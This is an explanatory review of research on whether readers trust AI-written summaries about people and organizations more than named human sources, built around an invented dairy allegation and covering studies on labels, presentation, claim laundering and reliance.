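# Do people trust AI summaries about people and organizations more than attributed human claims?

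## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI summary is a short answer that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by condensing several sources. Chatbots produce these summaries on request, and search engines place them above the usual links. Google calls its version an AI Overview. Many people now use AI summaries to learn about other people and organizations, such as a surgeon, a job applicant or a builder. They would once have found a newspaper article, a customer review or a forum thread, each with a name or at least a username on it. It is not yet clear whether readers believe the AI summary more. Psychologists were comparing trust in machines with trust in people long before ChatGPT, and they have found that people sometimes trust machines more and sometimes trust other people more.

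Take an invented company, Tarnwick Dairy, and an invented allegation, that it altered the temperature records of its delivery trucks. A reader could meet the allegation in any of these forms:

- In the *Eastport Courier*, under the byline of Ana Whitlock: "Paul Reyes, a dispatcher whom Tarnwick Dairy dismissed in March, says managers told him to alter the temperature records of delivery trucks. The company denies it."
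- On a truckers' forum, from a user called coldchain_dan who has posted there since 2019: "Drove for Tarnwick two years. They fix the temp logs. Ask anyone in the yard."
- In an AI summary, after a sentence on where the company is based: "Tarnwick Dairy altered the temperature records of its delivery trucks."

The newspaper report and the forum post are attributed claims, meaning statements presented as coming from an identifiable person or outlet.

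### What a name gives the reader

Because Reyes is named, readers can consider whether a dispatcher would have seen the records. His dismissal could make him less credible, if he holds a grudge, or more credible, if Tarnwick sacked him for objecting. Someone can also be held responsible for the claim, since Whitlock's editor can print a correction and Tarnwick can sue. The forum user gives readers less to judge and is harder to hold responsible, but they can scroll through his old posts, and another driver can reply that he is making it up.

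Sundar (2008) wrote in *The MAIN Model* that the classic way to judge information is by its source, and that the internet complicates this by layering sources. For example, a friend might email something from a newsgroup, where somebody had copied it from a newspaper's website, which had taken it from a wire report. An AI summary adds another layer and can hide the ones beneath it. A reader of the flat sentence about Tarnwick sees only the AI system, which has no first-hand knowledge of the yard. The system's developer did not make the allegation and has probably never heard of the dairy.

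A summary can turn "Reyes alleges it" into "it happened" just by dropping the speaker. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, call this "claim laundering". They had three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) cut about 2,000 news articles to roughly half their length, then had each model look for distortions in the summaries the other two wrote. On average, the models flagged laundering in 44.9% of summaries. They flagged omissions and additions about as often, but flagged only 1.4% of summaries for hiding who had committed a harmful act and none for swapping perpetrator and victim.

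The 44.9% figure is uncertain because the three judge models differed widely in what they flagged, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points across them. They also had to flag any claim that had lost its speaker, so a missing "police said" counted the same for a road closure as for a murder suspect. The experiment does show that small models often drop speakers, even in summaries that averaged 304 words. A two-sentence answer has less room for "according to", though Park and colleagues did not test anything that short.

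Laundering can also help the company. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of a drug recall. In one source, the manufacturer says that an impurity came from an outside solvent supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration trace the contamination to the manufacturer's own plant in Ohio. The language model's summary presented the company's defence as fact, mentioning "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and leaving out the Ohio plant.

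### What "trust more" can mean

The phrase covers at least three outcomes, and a study may measure only one of them.

Perceived credibility is how accurate, believable and trustworthy a reader finds a message or its source. Researchers measure it by asking readers. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024), participants scored each text on those three qualities from one to seven.

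Reliance is how far a reader's judgment or action moves towards what a source says, whatever trust the reader reports. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured it with a ratio called weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright.

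Another measure is whether the reader checks a claim by opening a source or looking for a second one. It should be recorded separately because people who can check a claim may not do so. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people still relied too much on chatbots when fact-checking was available, and that the habit of verifying depended on the user.

These outcomes don't have to change together. Suppose researchers show one group the *Courier* report and another the AI summary, and ask each reader, before and after reading, to estimate the chance that Tarnwick altered its records. The numbers below are invented.

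| Average result | *Courier* report | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility rating (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Estimated chance that the allegation is true, before reading | 20% | 20% |
| The same estimate after reading | 52% | 52% |
| Weight on the allegation (32 points out of a possible 80) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Readers who looked for another source | 30% | 12% |

People trust AI less, going by the credibility row. Tarnwick would care more about the estimates after reading, which are identical, and about how few readers of the AI summary went on to find the company's denial. These results are compatible because a question about credibility prompts readers to think about what AI is like in general. When they are asked about a dairy they have never heard of, they rely on the allegation because it is their only evidence.

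Experiments have found that people's stated trust doesn't always match their behaviour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's forecasts reported about equal confidence in the two, but most still bet on the human.

That bet was a mistake, because the model was the better forecaster. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's accuracy, so if a study finds that readers trust AI more, we can't tell whether that is good or bad until someone has checked which source was right. Testing for calibration requires both true and false claims. Anderl and colleagues, for instance, mixed accurate texts with partly inaccurate ones and measured the difference in readers' ratings.

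### Label effects and presentation effects

The *Courier* report and the AI summary differ in the name at the top, but also in length, tone, layout and whether Reyes appears. If readers believed the AI summary more, any of these differences could be the reason.

A label effect is the change in credibility when identical text is attributed to AI instead of to a person or an ordinary search. Researchers test for it by changing only the named source and keeping the wording and layout the same. A presentation effect is the change in credibility caused by format, wording or position on the page rather than by the named source. Researchers isolate the effect of format by keeping the wording and named source the same and changing how the text appears. If the text differs between sources, an apparent preference for AI may only be a preference for clear prose.

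AI summaries do supply clear prose. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the summarizers built into Edge, Chrome and Comet tended to make news articles clearer, tone down the writer's personal voice and remove clickbait. The summaries were also dense, detached and often duller, with 78% of the most engaging articles losing some of their appeal. A reader could easily mistake that flat style for impartiality, no matter who the summary was attributed to.

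Anderl and colleagues came close to separating the effect of presentation from the effect of the label "AI". Across two experiments, 1,222 participants received the same information as a static encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot answer that appeared on screen as if being typed, or as speech from a voice assistant. In the second experiment, some participants saw brands (Wikipedia, ChatGPT, Alexa) and others saw generic versions. Presentation changed the credibility ratings, with the voice assistant rated above the encyclopedia in both experiments, but branding made no detectable difference (p = 0.97). In the second experiment, people were also worse at telling accurate from inaccurate text when it came from the chatbot than when it was a static entry, although the first experiment found no significant difference. Participants who saw the generic chatbot still knew it was a chatbot, so the study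 leaves open whether the label "AI" has an effect.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, also tried to separate the effect of conversational format from that of machine authorship. They included forum posts, which are conversational like a chatbot's answers but written by people. Their 405 participants read health claims as an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated the false claims as more credible in both the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article. Trust in machines alone cannot explain the higher ratings for the forum version.

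Outside the laboratory, however, the AI summary often omits the words "Reyes says", and that omission may do more to convince readers than any label. If an experiment restores the phrase to hold the text constant for a fair comparison, it removes part of what Tarnwick would complain about.

### What psychology would predict

The case for expecting people to trust AI summaries more rests largely on the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people take a machine's output to be objective and free of ideological bias. Sundar described it in 2008 to explain an earlier experiment. Participants had read identical online news stories and believed that one of four selectors had chosen them: news editors, other users, the computer or the participants themselves. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. But the computer's supposed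 role was only to select stories that people had written, and participants favoured other users most as selectors. Sundar also expected a humanlike interface to weaken the heuristic, and chatbots have very humanlike interfaces.

*Machine Heuristic* (2019), a later test by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent that asked for their credit card number. Participants who already believed machines were safer than people were more willing to give the number to a machine agent than to a human one. The kind of agent made no difference to participants without that belief, so the heuristic may apply to only some readers.

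Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to follow advice more closely when it seems to come from an algorithm than when it seems to come from people. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from earlier participants. This difference is a label effect, measured by how much people relied on the advice. The effect was smaller when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

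The algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found is narrower than the name suggests, though later writers often cite it as the opposite finding. In their main task, participants predicted how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether the model or a human would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model err were less likely to pick it, even though 83% of those who watched both forecasters saw the model do better. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the model err picked it more often than the human. The two findings are therefore consistent, because people lean towards algorithms until they watch one make mistakes.

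It is hard to say how these findings apply to readers of AI summaries. Most readers have probably heard that chatbots make things up, which should push them towards aversion. But feedback drove aversion in the experiments, and readers get none on the particular claim about Tarnwick. Both sets of studies also dealt mainly with numerical questions that had a right answer, which are very different from accusations of misconduct. More recent work finds little preference either way. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings split about evenly. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) put AI or human labels on news articles and social media posts and got mostly equal credibility ratings, with posts labelled human rated slightly higher. The sensible starting guess seems to be a small difference in trust or none.

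### Why claims about people and organizations are a special case

A belief that machines do not gossip may be one reason for the machine heuristic, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that chatbots do gossip, in a thin sense that doesn't require consciousness. They define gossip as a speaker telling a hearer something about an absent subject that goes beyond common knowledge and usually concerns a breach of a norm. The allegation against Tarnwick meets every condition if the subject can be a company rather than a person.

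Those same conditions make such a claim hard to check. A reader can test a recipe by cooking it or code by running it, but to test the claim about Tarnwick she would need the truck records. The matter is not common knowledge, so she also can't compare the claim with anything she remembers.

It also matters that the person being described is absent from the conversation. Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology reporter who published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Afterwards, other companies' chatbots began to produce hostile remarks about him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long tirade with "I hate Kevin Roose". He found out because friends and readers sent him screenshots. The remarks were mostly opinions, given in reply to questions such as how the chatbot felt about him,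 so the case offers little evidence about false factual claims. But it does show that people may not learn what chatbots say about them until someone tells them, and few people have a newspaper's readers to alert them.

A user whose dinner is spoiled by a bad recipe may switch to another product, which gives the developer a reason to improve. If the claim about Tarnwick is false, the user buys different milk and is no worse off, so the developer sees a satisfied customer. Tarnwick loses the sale. It could ask for a correction or sue, as some plaintiffs have begun to do, but only if somebody shows it the summary.

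## Experiments that credit the same words to AI or to people

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how the label "AI" affects trust, using the AI Overviews that Google generated for nine queries they entered in January 2024. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four concerned inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines and the harms of climate change.

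### One answer, two labels

That spring, 4,927 US adults read answers to all nine queries in random order. For one group of 814, Li and Aral removed the source links and said that generative AI had written the answers. Another 842 people read the same words formatted as a featured snippet, the box in which Google quotes a web page. Li and Aral told them that the answers did not come from generative AI. After each answer, participants rated how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings into one measure of trust. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

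The remaining participants saw the AI version with something added:

- **References** (785 people): clickable links to sources. For three of the nine answers, chosen at random, one link could be broken or lead to an irrelevant page.
- **Uncertainty highlighting** (817 people): green on statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content, and orange on statements for which it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had only orange.
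- **Explanation** (812 people): a short text, adapted from Google's own, on how AI search works and where it goes wrong.
- **Social feedback** (857 people): a made-up percentage of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful, either high (65 to 95) or low (5 to 35).

The table shows changes in points on the seven-point scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant at the 5% level in the stricter of two tests that Li and Aral ran.

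| Version shown | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text as traditional search | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14* |
| AI answer with references | Plain AI answer | +0.09* | +0.12* |
| AI answer with highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.16* | −0.18* |
| AI answer with explanation | Plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| AI answer with social feedback | Plain AI answer | +0.02 | +0.02 |
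| One invalid reference | All references valid | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Orange highlighting only | Orange and green | −0.34* | −0.49* |
| Low helpfulness figure | High helpfulness figure | −0.21* | −0.29* |

Only the first row tests the label, which changed trust by 0.04 points, less than 1% of the scale's range. This effect was significant in Li and Aral's main regression. They then used randomization inference, reshuffling the group assignments 500 times, and chance alone produced a gap that large about 27% of the time. The label's effect on trust was the only result in the experiment whose significance changed under this check.

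This is probably because the regression treated the 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine of them, so a generally suspicious person's distrust was counted nine times. Li and Aral's abstract nonetheless opens with their weakest result, that people trust AI search less than traditional search. The evidence that people are reluctant to share AI answers is stronger, because that result held up after the reshuffling.

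The AI label clearly lowered trust on only one of the nine topics, a query about government policy to fight inflation. That answer wrongly recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. Both groups read the same error, so the word "AI" may have made people look harder for mistakes. The result could also be due to chance, since comparing nine topics makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference.

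In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links to an answer raised trust by about twice as much as the AI label lowered it, and replacing a good link with a bad one made no detectable difference. People shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, with most of the extra time on the first few. Even so, those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it no less than the others did. Highlighting lowered trust even when it included green marks of confidence, and lowered it further when every mark was orange. The explanation had no effect on trust on average, though people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

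These results apply only in part to Tarnwick. Neither version named a reporter like Ana Whitlock, because the alternative to AI was "traditional search" rather than a person. Changing the AI answer to a featured snippet altered the layout as well as the label. The topics were also policy questions that most Americans have already heard plenty about. A reader with settled views on gun control may not care who wrote the answer, whereas a reader who has never heard of Tarnwick has only the source and the sentence to go on. That could make the label matter more to her, or it could make her accept whatever she reads first.

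Li and Aral also measured how often Google showed AI answers by running 11,372 real queries in seven countries in late 2024. AI answers appeared for 49% of questions but only 4% of queries aimed at reaching a particular site, which are often just the name of a brand or organization. Someone searching at that time would probably have been much more likely to see an AI answer after asking whether Tarnwick Dairy's milk was safe than after typing only the dairy's name.

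### AI against human authors

Experiments that compare AI with a human author have mostly used news. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang pooled 30 of them and found that crediting a machine lowered credibility slightly. Kim, Lee and Park later combined 41 effects from 31 studies and also found that the AI label slightly lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. The near-equal ratings that Ptaszek and Metzger got for news and social media posts are consistent with these findings.

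Kim and colleagues also looked for conditions that make the penalty larger. They expected it to depend on how value-laden the topic was, which would matter for accusations of misconduct, but that difference was not significant. The only condition that mattered was who had actually written the article, with a larger penalty for the AI label when the writer was a human than when it was an AI. Experiments that put an AI label on a journalist's prose therefore probably overstate the penalty for real AI summaries, which are written by AI.

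Part of the penalty may come from what readers think the label means. In the first study in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 1,976 Americans rated headlines in 2023. AI had written some of the headlines and people had written the others, and the researchers put AI labels on some of each. Readers doubted the labelled headlines even when they were true and even when a human had written them, because they assumed that AI had written them entirely on its own.

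If that is right, a milder label should reduce credibility less. Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger tested this with 415 people, as described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. Each person read a story of about 120 words on a fashion trend, attributed to either Reuters or a marketing firm's blog and carrying one of three AI labels. On a seven-point scale, the story's average credibility score was 5.03 when labelled "AI-influenced", 4.41 when labelled "AI-assisted" and 3.85 when labelled "AI-generated". That spread of more than a point is far larger than any difference in Li and Aral's experiment.

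Some of it is probably justified, however. A footnote explained what each term meant, so readers may have been judging three different ways of producing news rather than three words for the same thing. Every version involved AI, so the experiment can't show how much AI lowers ratings compared with a human author. The label hardly changed ratings of the outlet (5.21 for Reuters and 4.61 for the blog), as opposed to the message.

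*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) is closer to Reyes and Whitlock because it compares AI with an identifiable person. The study showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice. For a third of participants, the adviser was "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse answering through an online portal. For the others, it was either an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or ChatGPT. The patients asked about eating eggs to lower cholesterol, about chest pain and about freezing their eggs.

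In the cholesterol and chest-pain scenarios, the human nurse's advice scored 3.53 for credibility on a five-point scale, against 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The AI nurse was described as a medical specialist but scored no higher than ChatGPT. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while accurate advice that went against it scored 3.12, and this pattern held for all three advisers. A reader who already thinks food companies cut corners may likewise need little persuading about Tarnwick, whether the claim comes from an AI or a person.

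Landrum and colleagues found that people did not see the AI advisers as less politically biased than the nurse, even when the advice on egg freezing leaned conservative or liberal. The researchers had expected the AI advisers to seem less biased, as the machine heuristic would suggest. The result is only mild evidence against the heuristic, because the typical participant saw no political bias in any version, so believing that machines are neutral could have made little difference.

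The more participants agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", however, the more competent they found the AI nurse. Those who agreed more did not rate ChatGPT any higher, so the pattern isn't a general liking for machines. People who distrust newspapers might likewise prefer to hear about Tarnwick from an AI system rather than from the *Courier*, but participants in this experiment did not judge a newspaper.

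In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the label. Readers do badly when they have to work out the author themselves. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, gave 69 people with training in machine learning or a related field three kinds of research summary: the original human abstract, a version edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some participants knew which was which. The others had to guess, and their guesses were confident but unreliable.

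Readers still generally gave higher ratings to text they believed a person had written. This may not be the same effect that labels have, because the guesses were not random. A reader who found an abstract muddled may have concluded for that reason that AI wrote it. The ratings by actual authorship are easier to interpret. Readers liked the edited abstracts best and the fully generated ones least. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and by now old, so the low ratings for its unaided writing are weak evidence about the systems people use today.

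### The same words in a different format

Anderl and colleagues found that the same information seemed less credible as an encyclopedia entry than as speech from a voice assistant. Yet when asked how trustworthy they found each kind of source in general, participants rated online encyclopedias highest. Bayer (2024) reported the credibility finding to Wikipedia's community in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*.

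People rate encyclopedias in general by their reputation, but when they rate a paragraph they have just read or heard, they also draw on what the experience was like. Although none of the participants had conversed with anything, they felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when the information came from the chatbot (3.72 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment) than when it came from the encyclopedia (2.49). That feeling predicted higher credibility ratings, as did ease of understanding and enjoyment.

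There is a less worrying explanation for part of the gap. Half of the texts contained errors, which are easier to catch when reading than when listening. Wikipedia's lower ratings may partly mean that its readers noticed more mistakes. If so, the encyclopedia format helped people be suspicious when they had reason to be, rather than making them unfairly suspicious.

In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Huschens and colleagues showed 606 people text written by humans and by a language model, formatted to look like ChatGPT, Wikipedia or plain text. Credibility ratings were similar across the three formats. Li and Aral cite the same work for its finding that people thought the AI's factual writing was clearer and more engaging. The format result is now mainly of historical interest because the models and the public's experience of them have changed a great deal. It is still consistent with Anderl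 and colleagues' results if logos and page design matter little and the sense of being spoken to matters more. Anderl and colleagues' own comparison of branded and unbranded versions also suggests this.

### Liking the text and distrusting the label

Huschens and colleagues' readers liked AI writing, and Akpinar and colleagues review several other experiments in which people preferred AI text when they weren't told its source. Parshakov and colleagues found this with answers to questions, and the preference shrank once participants learned that AI had written them. Zhang and Gosline found something similar for advertisements. Walker and colleagues found that students preferred ChatGPT's correct answers to those of experts when the sources were hidden, but leaned towards the experts when the sources were shown.

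Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested separately how trust in an answer depends on who wrote it and who is credited with it. They took health questions such as "What to do for burns?" from a public dataset that included answers by certified professionals, and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. In an online survey, 142 people read either the professionals' answers or GPT-4's. Each answer was labelled as coming from a human professional or from AI, and participants didn't know that some labels were false. They trusted the answers written by AI more than those written by professionals. They also trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI, whoever had written them. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

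There is no contradiction here, as a little arithmetic shows. Write C(text, label) for the credibility of a text by one author under a given label. The difference between an AI summary as readers meet it and a human account as readers meet it then splits into two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C(\text{AI}, \text{AI}) - C(\text{human}, \text{human}) ={}& \underbrace{C(\text{AI}, \text{AI}) - C(\text{AI}, \text{human})}_{\text{effect of the label}} \\
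&+ \underbrace{C(\text{AI}, \text{human}) - C(\text{human}, \text{human})}_{\text{effect of the text}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers rate the AI's sentence about Tarnwick 4.5 out of 7 when they know AI wrote it and 4.8 when they think a reporter did, and that they rate Whitlock's own report 4.4. The AI label lowers the summary's rating by 0.3 points, but without that label the text rates 0.4 points higher than Whitlock's report. Readers therefore believe the AI summary slightly more, despite distrusting AI. An experiment that holds the wording fixed can measure only the 0.3-point effect of the label.

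The label "AI" can make readers trust a text less because it reminds them of made-up facts, but clear, orderly prose tends to seem more believable because it is easy to take in. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that the prose may matter more than the label, and that readers who say they trust AI and people equally may still judge the AI's answers more credible.

People may prefer the AI's text for reasons other than clarity. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4's answers may have been better than the professionals'. A summary about Tarnwick could also gain credibility by leaving out Reyes and the company's denial, and the formula would include that gain in the effect of the text.

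### Whether the ratings predict belief

Readers who rate an AI answer a third of a point lower may still believe it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this with messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Some of the more than 1,500 American participants saw a label crediting AI, and others saw one crediting a human expert. According to *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026), the messages shifted opinion by almost ten percentage points, and although most people believed the labels, the labels did not change the shift.

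Other experiments show a weaker version of the same split. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made an article about universal basic income seem less accurate to participants but had few other effects. Landrum and colleagues found that participants rated the human nurse 0.40 points higher than the AI nurse on a five-point scale of credibility, but only 0.16 points higher on a four-point scale of whether the patient should take the advice. As a share of each scale, the second gap was half the first.

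So ratings of labelled text seem to be a poor guide to what readers believe, at least for policy arguments. This is less certain for accusations. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons that a reader can weigh without caring who wrote them. The claim about Tarnwick is a bare report of fact, and the only reason to accept it is that the source might know. A label could therefore matter more for an allegation than it did for the policy messages. The headline experiment is a closer match, since a headline also asserts something readers can't work out for themselves, and there the label did lower judgments of accuracy.

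On the other hand, people do seem willing to believe an AI system about facts they can't check. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), 1,000 participants rated 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility, some saw a political bias rating from the company Ground News, some saw that rating reversed, and a control group saw none of these. ChatGPT's assessments influenced the ratings more than the Ground News labels or the numbers of likes and shares did. This shows that participants relied on an AI judgment when they had little else to go on. It doesn't prove that people trust ChatGPT more than Ground News, because a political bias rating, unlike ChatGPT's assessment, isn't a judgment about whether a headline is true.

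Li and Aral argue that trust ratings predict behaviour, because participants who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more and spent less time on each page. Both relationships are statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. Each extra point of trust was associated with about a tenth of a click more and one second less reading, and trust explained around 0.1% of the variation in either. The clicks are also hard to interpret because the rating questions were on the same page as the answer, so the count of about eight clicks per page would have included clicks made to fill in the survey.

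Two features of these experiments probably make readers look more wary of AI than they are in daily life. The first is that the experiments screen for attention. Landrum and colleagues removed everyone who couldn't name the source of the advice, and Merle and colleagues excluded 53 of their 500 recruits for misremembering the label. These exclusions make sense for studying how a label affects people who notice it. But someone skimming search results on a phone may miss the label, in which case it can't make them more cautious.

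Researchers also assign participants to AI, whereas outside the laboratory people choose it. In Li and Aral's sample, 15% had never used generative AI and about a third had never used it for search, yet their ratings counted towards the average. Frequent users trusted the AI answers significantly more, as did people with a college degree or a job in technology. Somebody who asks a chatbot about Tarnwick is likely to be a frequent user. The average American's mild distrust does little to protect the dairy if the people asking don't share it. AI Overviews are an exception because they appear whether or not the searcher wants them.

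A label might still protect Tarnwick by prompting readers to check. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), participants read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. They checked sources least often with no disclosure and most often with the detailed one. If labels on AI summaries had the same effect, a reader might believe the allegation just as much at first but then find the company's denial, which would help Tarnwick more than a slightly lower credibility score. But the experiment used news stories that AI had helped to produce, and a reader who opens a chatbot to save time may be less inclined to check.

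A label that lowers belief may still not be useful, because it lowers belief in true statements too. Lin and Zhang had 433 people judge correct and incorrect science posts, like those on social media, with and without a notice that AI had produced them. The notice made the correct posts seem less credible. An AI summary of Tarnwick would typically surround the one false statement with several true ones, such as where the company is based or what it sells. An "AI-generated" label applies equally to all of them, so it doesn't help the reader tell which one to doubt.

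## Experiments that show AI summaries beside human accounts

The label experiments gave each reader one text and varied its stated author. In practice, an AI summary often appears above the human statements it condenses, so readers can compare them. Someone looking up Tarnwick Dairy might first see the flat sentence about its temperature records, with the truckers' forum further down. Experiments that reproduce this layout can't isolate the effect of the label, but they can show which text changes people's minds.

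*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this situation, though it is about Amazon products. The researchers asked 278 US adults to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants saw the title, picture and description, then either Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and then the other. After each step, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either the summary or the reviews first for all four products.

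The summaries and the reviews each came in a positive and a negative version. The positive reviews had four or five stars on Amazon and the negative ones had one or two, though participants saw only the text. For the summaries, the researchers took Amazon's real wording and reversed its judgments by hand. For example, the camera's autofocus was "fast and better than the A7Riii" in one version and "slow and not better than the A7Riii" in the other. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination, including two in which the summary and the reviews contradicted each other.

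### Which source moved people more

Wang and colleagues measured directional influence, meaning how far a rating moved towards the source that a person had just read:

$$\text{directional influence} = (\text{rating after} - \text{rating before}) \times \text{valence}$$

Valence is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. If someone rates the camera 4, reads the negative summary and then rates it 2, the influence is −2 × −1 = +2. A result below zero would mean the person moved away from the source.

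On average, the AI summary shifted attitudes by 0.64 points in its own direction. To compare it with the reviews, the researchers fitted an equation to both sets of shifts. For a person whose previous rating was average, it reads:

$$\text{shift in attitude} = 0.594 - 0.102A + 0.672C - 0.589AC + 0.250F$$

Here A is 1 for the AI summary and 0 for the reviews, C is 1 if the two sources contradict each other, and F is 1 if the summary came first. For people who saw the reviews first, F is 0 and the last term drops out. The shift towards a summary that contradicts the reviews is then 0.594 − 0.102 + 0.672 − 0.589, or 0.575. The other cases follow in the same way:

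| Reviews shown first | Shift towards reviews | Shift towards AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| The sources agree | 0.594 | 0.492 |
| The sources conflict | 1.266 | 0.575 |

The difference in the top row is not statistically significant. In the bottom row, the reviews moved attitudes more than twice as far as the summary did. Purchase intentions followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would side with the summary instead, especially when the two conflicted.

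The paper concludes that the source alone made no difference, which understates the reviews' effect. The figure of 0.102 applies only to products on which the two sources agreed. Using the same equation, the average shift across agreement and conflict, and across both orders, is about 1.06 points for the reviews and 0.66 for the summary.

The bottom row also needs some care, because the equation adds the same amount for conflict whichever source came first. A person who reads the reviews first doesn't yet know that the summary will contradict them, so the conflict can't have changed her reaction to the reviews. Almost all of the 0.672 must therefore come from people who read the summary first and then read reviews that disagreed with it. The true effect on them was probably a good deal larger.

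The summary changed attitudes less than the reviews did, partly because people more often kept the same attitude after reading it. When the sources conflicted, 46.2% of attitude ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 22.5% after the reviews. When the sources agreed, the figures were 55.0% and 43.2%, and people who did change their ratings changed them by about the same amount after either source.

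That need not mean they distrusted AI. One camera reviewer described a shutter that jammed during a photo shoot and a client who got a full refund. The matching summary read "customers are disappointed with the results". A summary that bland might have done worse than the reviews even if a person had written it, and Wang and colleagues did not test a human-written summary. Amazon's summaries also begin with the words "Customers say", so they draw on the customers' authority. The sentence about Tarnwick has no such opening, and nobody has tested whether its absence would make the sentence more or less convincing.

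### Coming first and being negative

The summary's position mattered more than its authorship. Averaged across the summary and the reviews, shifts were 0.250 points larger when the summary came first. But in a separate analysis of the summary alone, the difference was 0.503 points, while the reviews were about equally influential in either position.

Negative summaries also had more effect than positive ones, above all when they came first. The coefficients of that separate analysis give these average shifts in attitude for the AI summary:

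| | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the reviews | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| Shown after the reviews | 0.62 | 0.16 |

A negative summary that came first moved people's ratings by more than a third of the five-point scale's range.

Some of the gap between the effects of negative and positive summaries may come from the five-point rating scale. If the seller's own description, which participants had just read, left someone at 4, a positive summary could raise the rating by at most one point, while a negative one could lower it by three. The researchers adjusted for the previous rating, but by the same amount for positive and negative summaries, which doesn't remove the problem. Still, reputations outside the experiment have a similar limit. Most people assume that a dairy they have never heard of keeps its milk cold, so an accusation can change their opinion more than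 praise can.

Summaries shown second may also have had little effect for a reason other than distrust. Someone who has just read four reviews learns little from a paragraph about what reviewers think, so she has little reason to change her mind, whoever wrote it. Reviews that follow a summary add details that the summary left out.

Wang and colleagues point out that Amazon and Google usually put the summary first, where it has the most influence. Their participants then had to read the reviews, which could correct the summary, but a shopper at home can stop before reading them. Contradiction also seems to make people want more information. Participants felt they had all the information they needed in 89.3% of cases when the sources agreed and 80.6% when they conflicted. Someone who reads only the summary about Tarnwick sees no contradiction, and so has one less reason to look for the company's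 denial.

### Unrecognized reliance

After each product, participants ranked the description, the AI summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. On average, they ranked the reviews as most helpful, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The average rank was 1.33 for the reviews, 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary.

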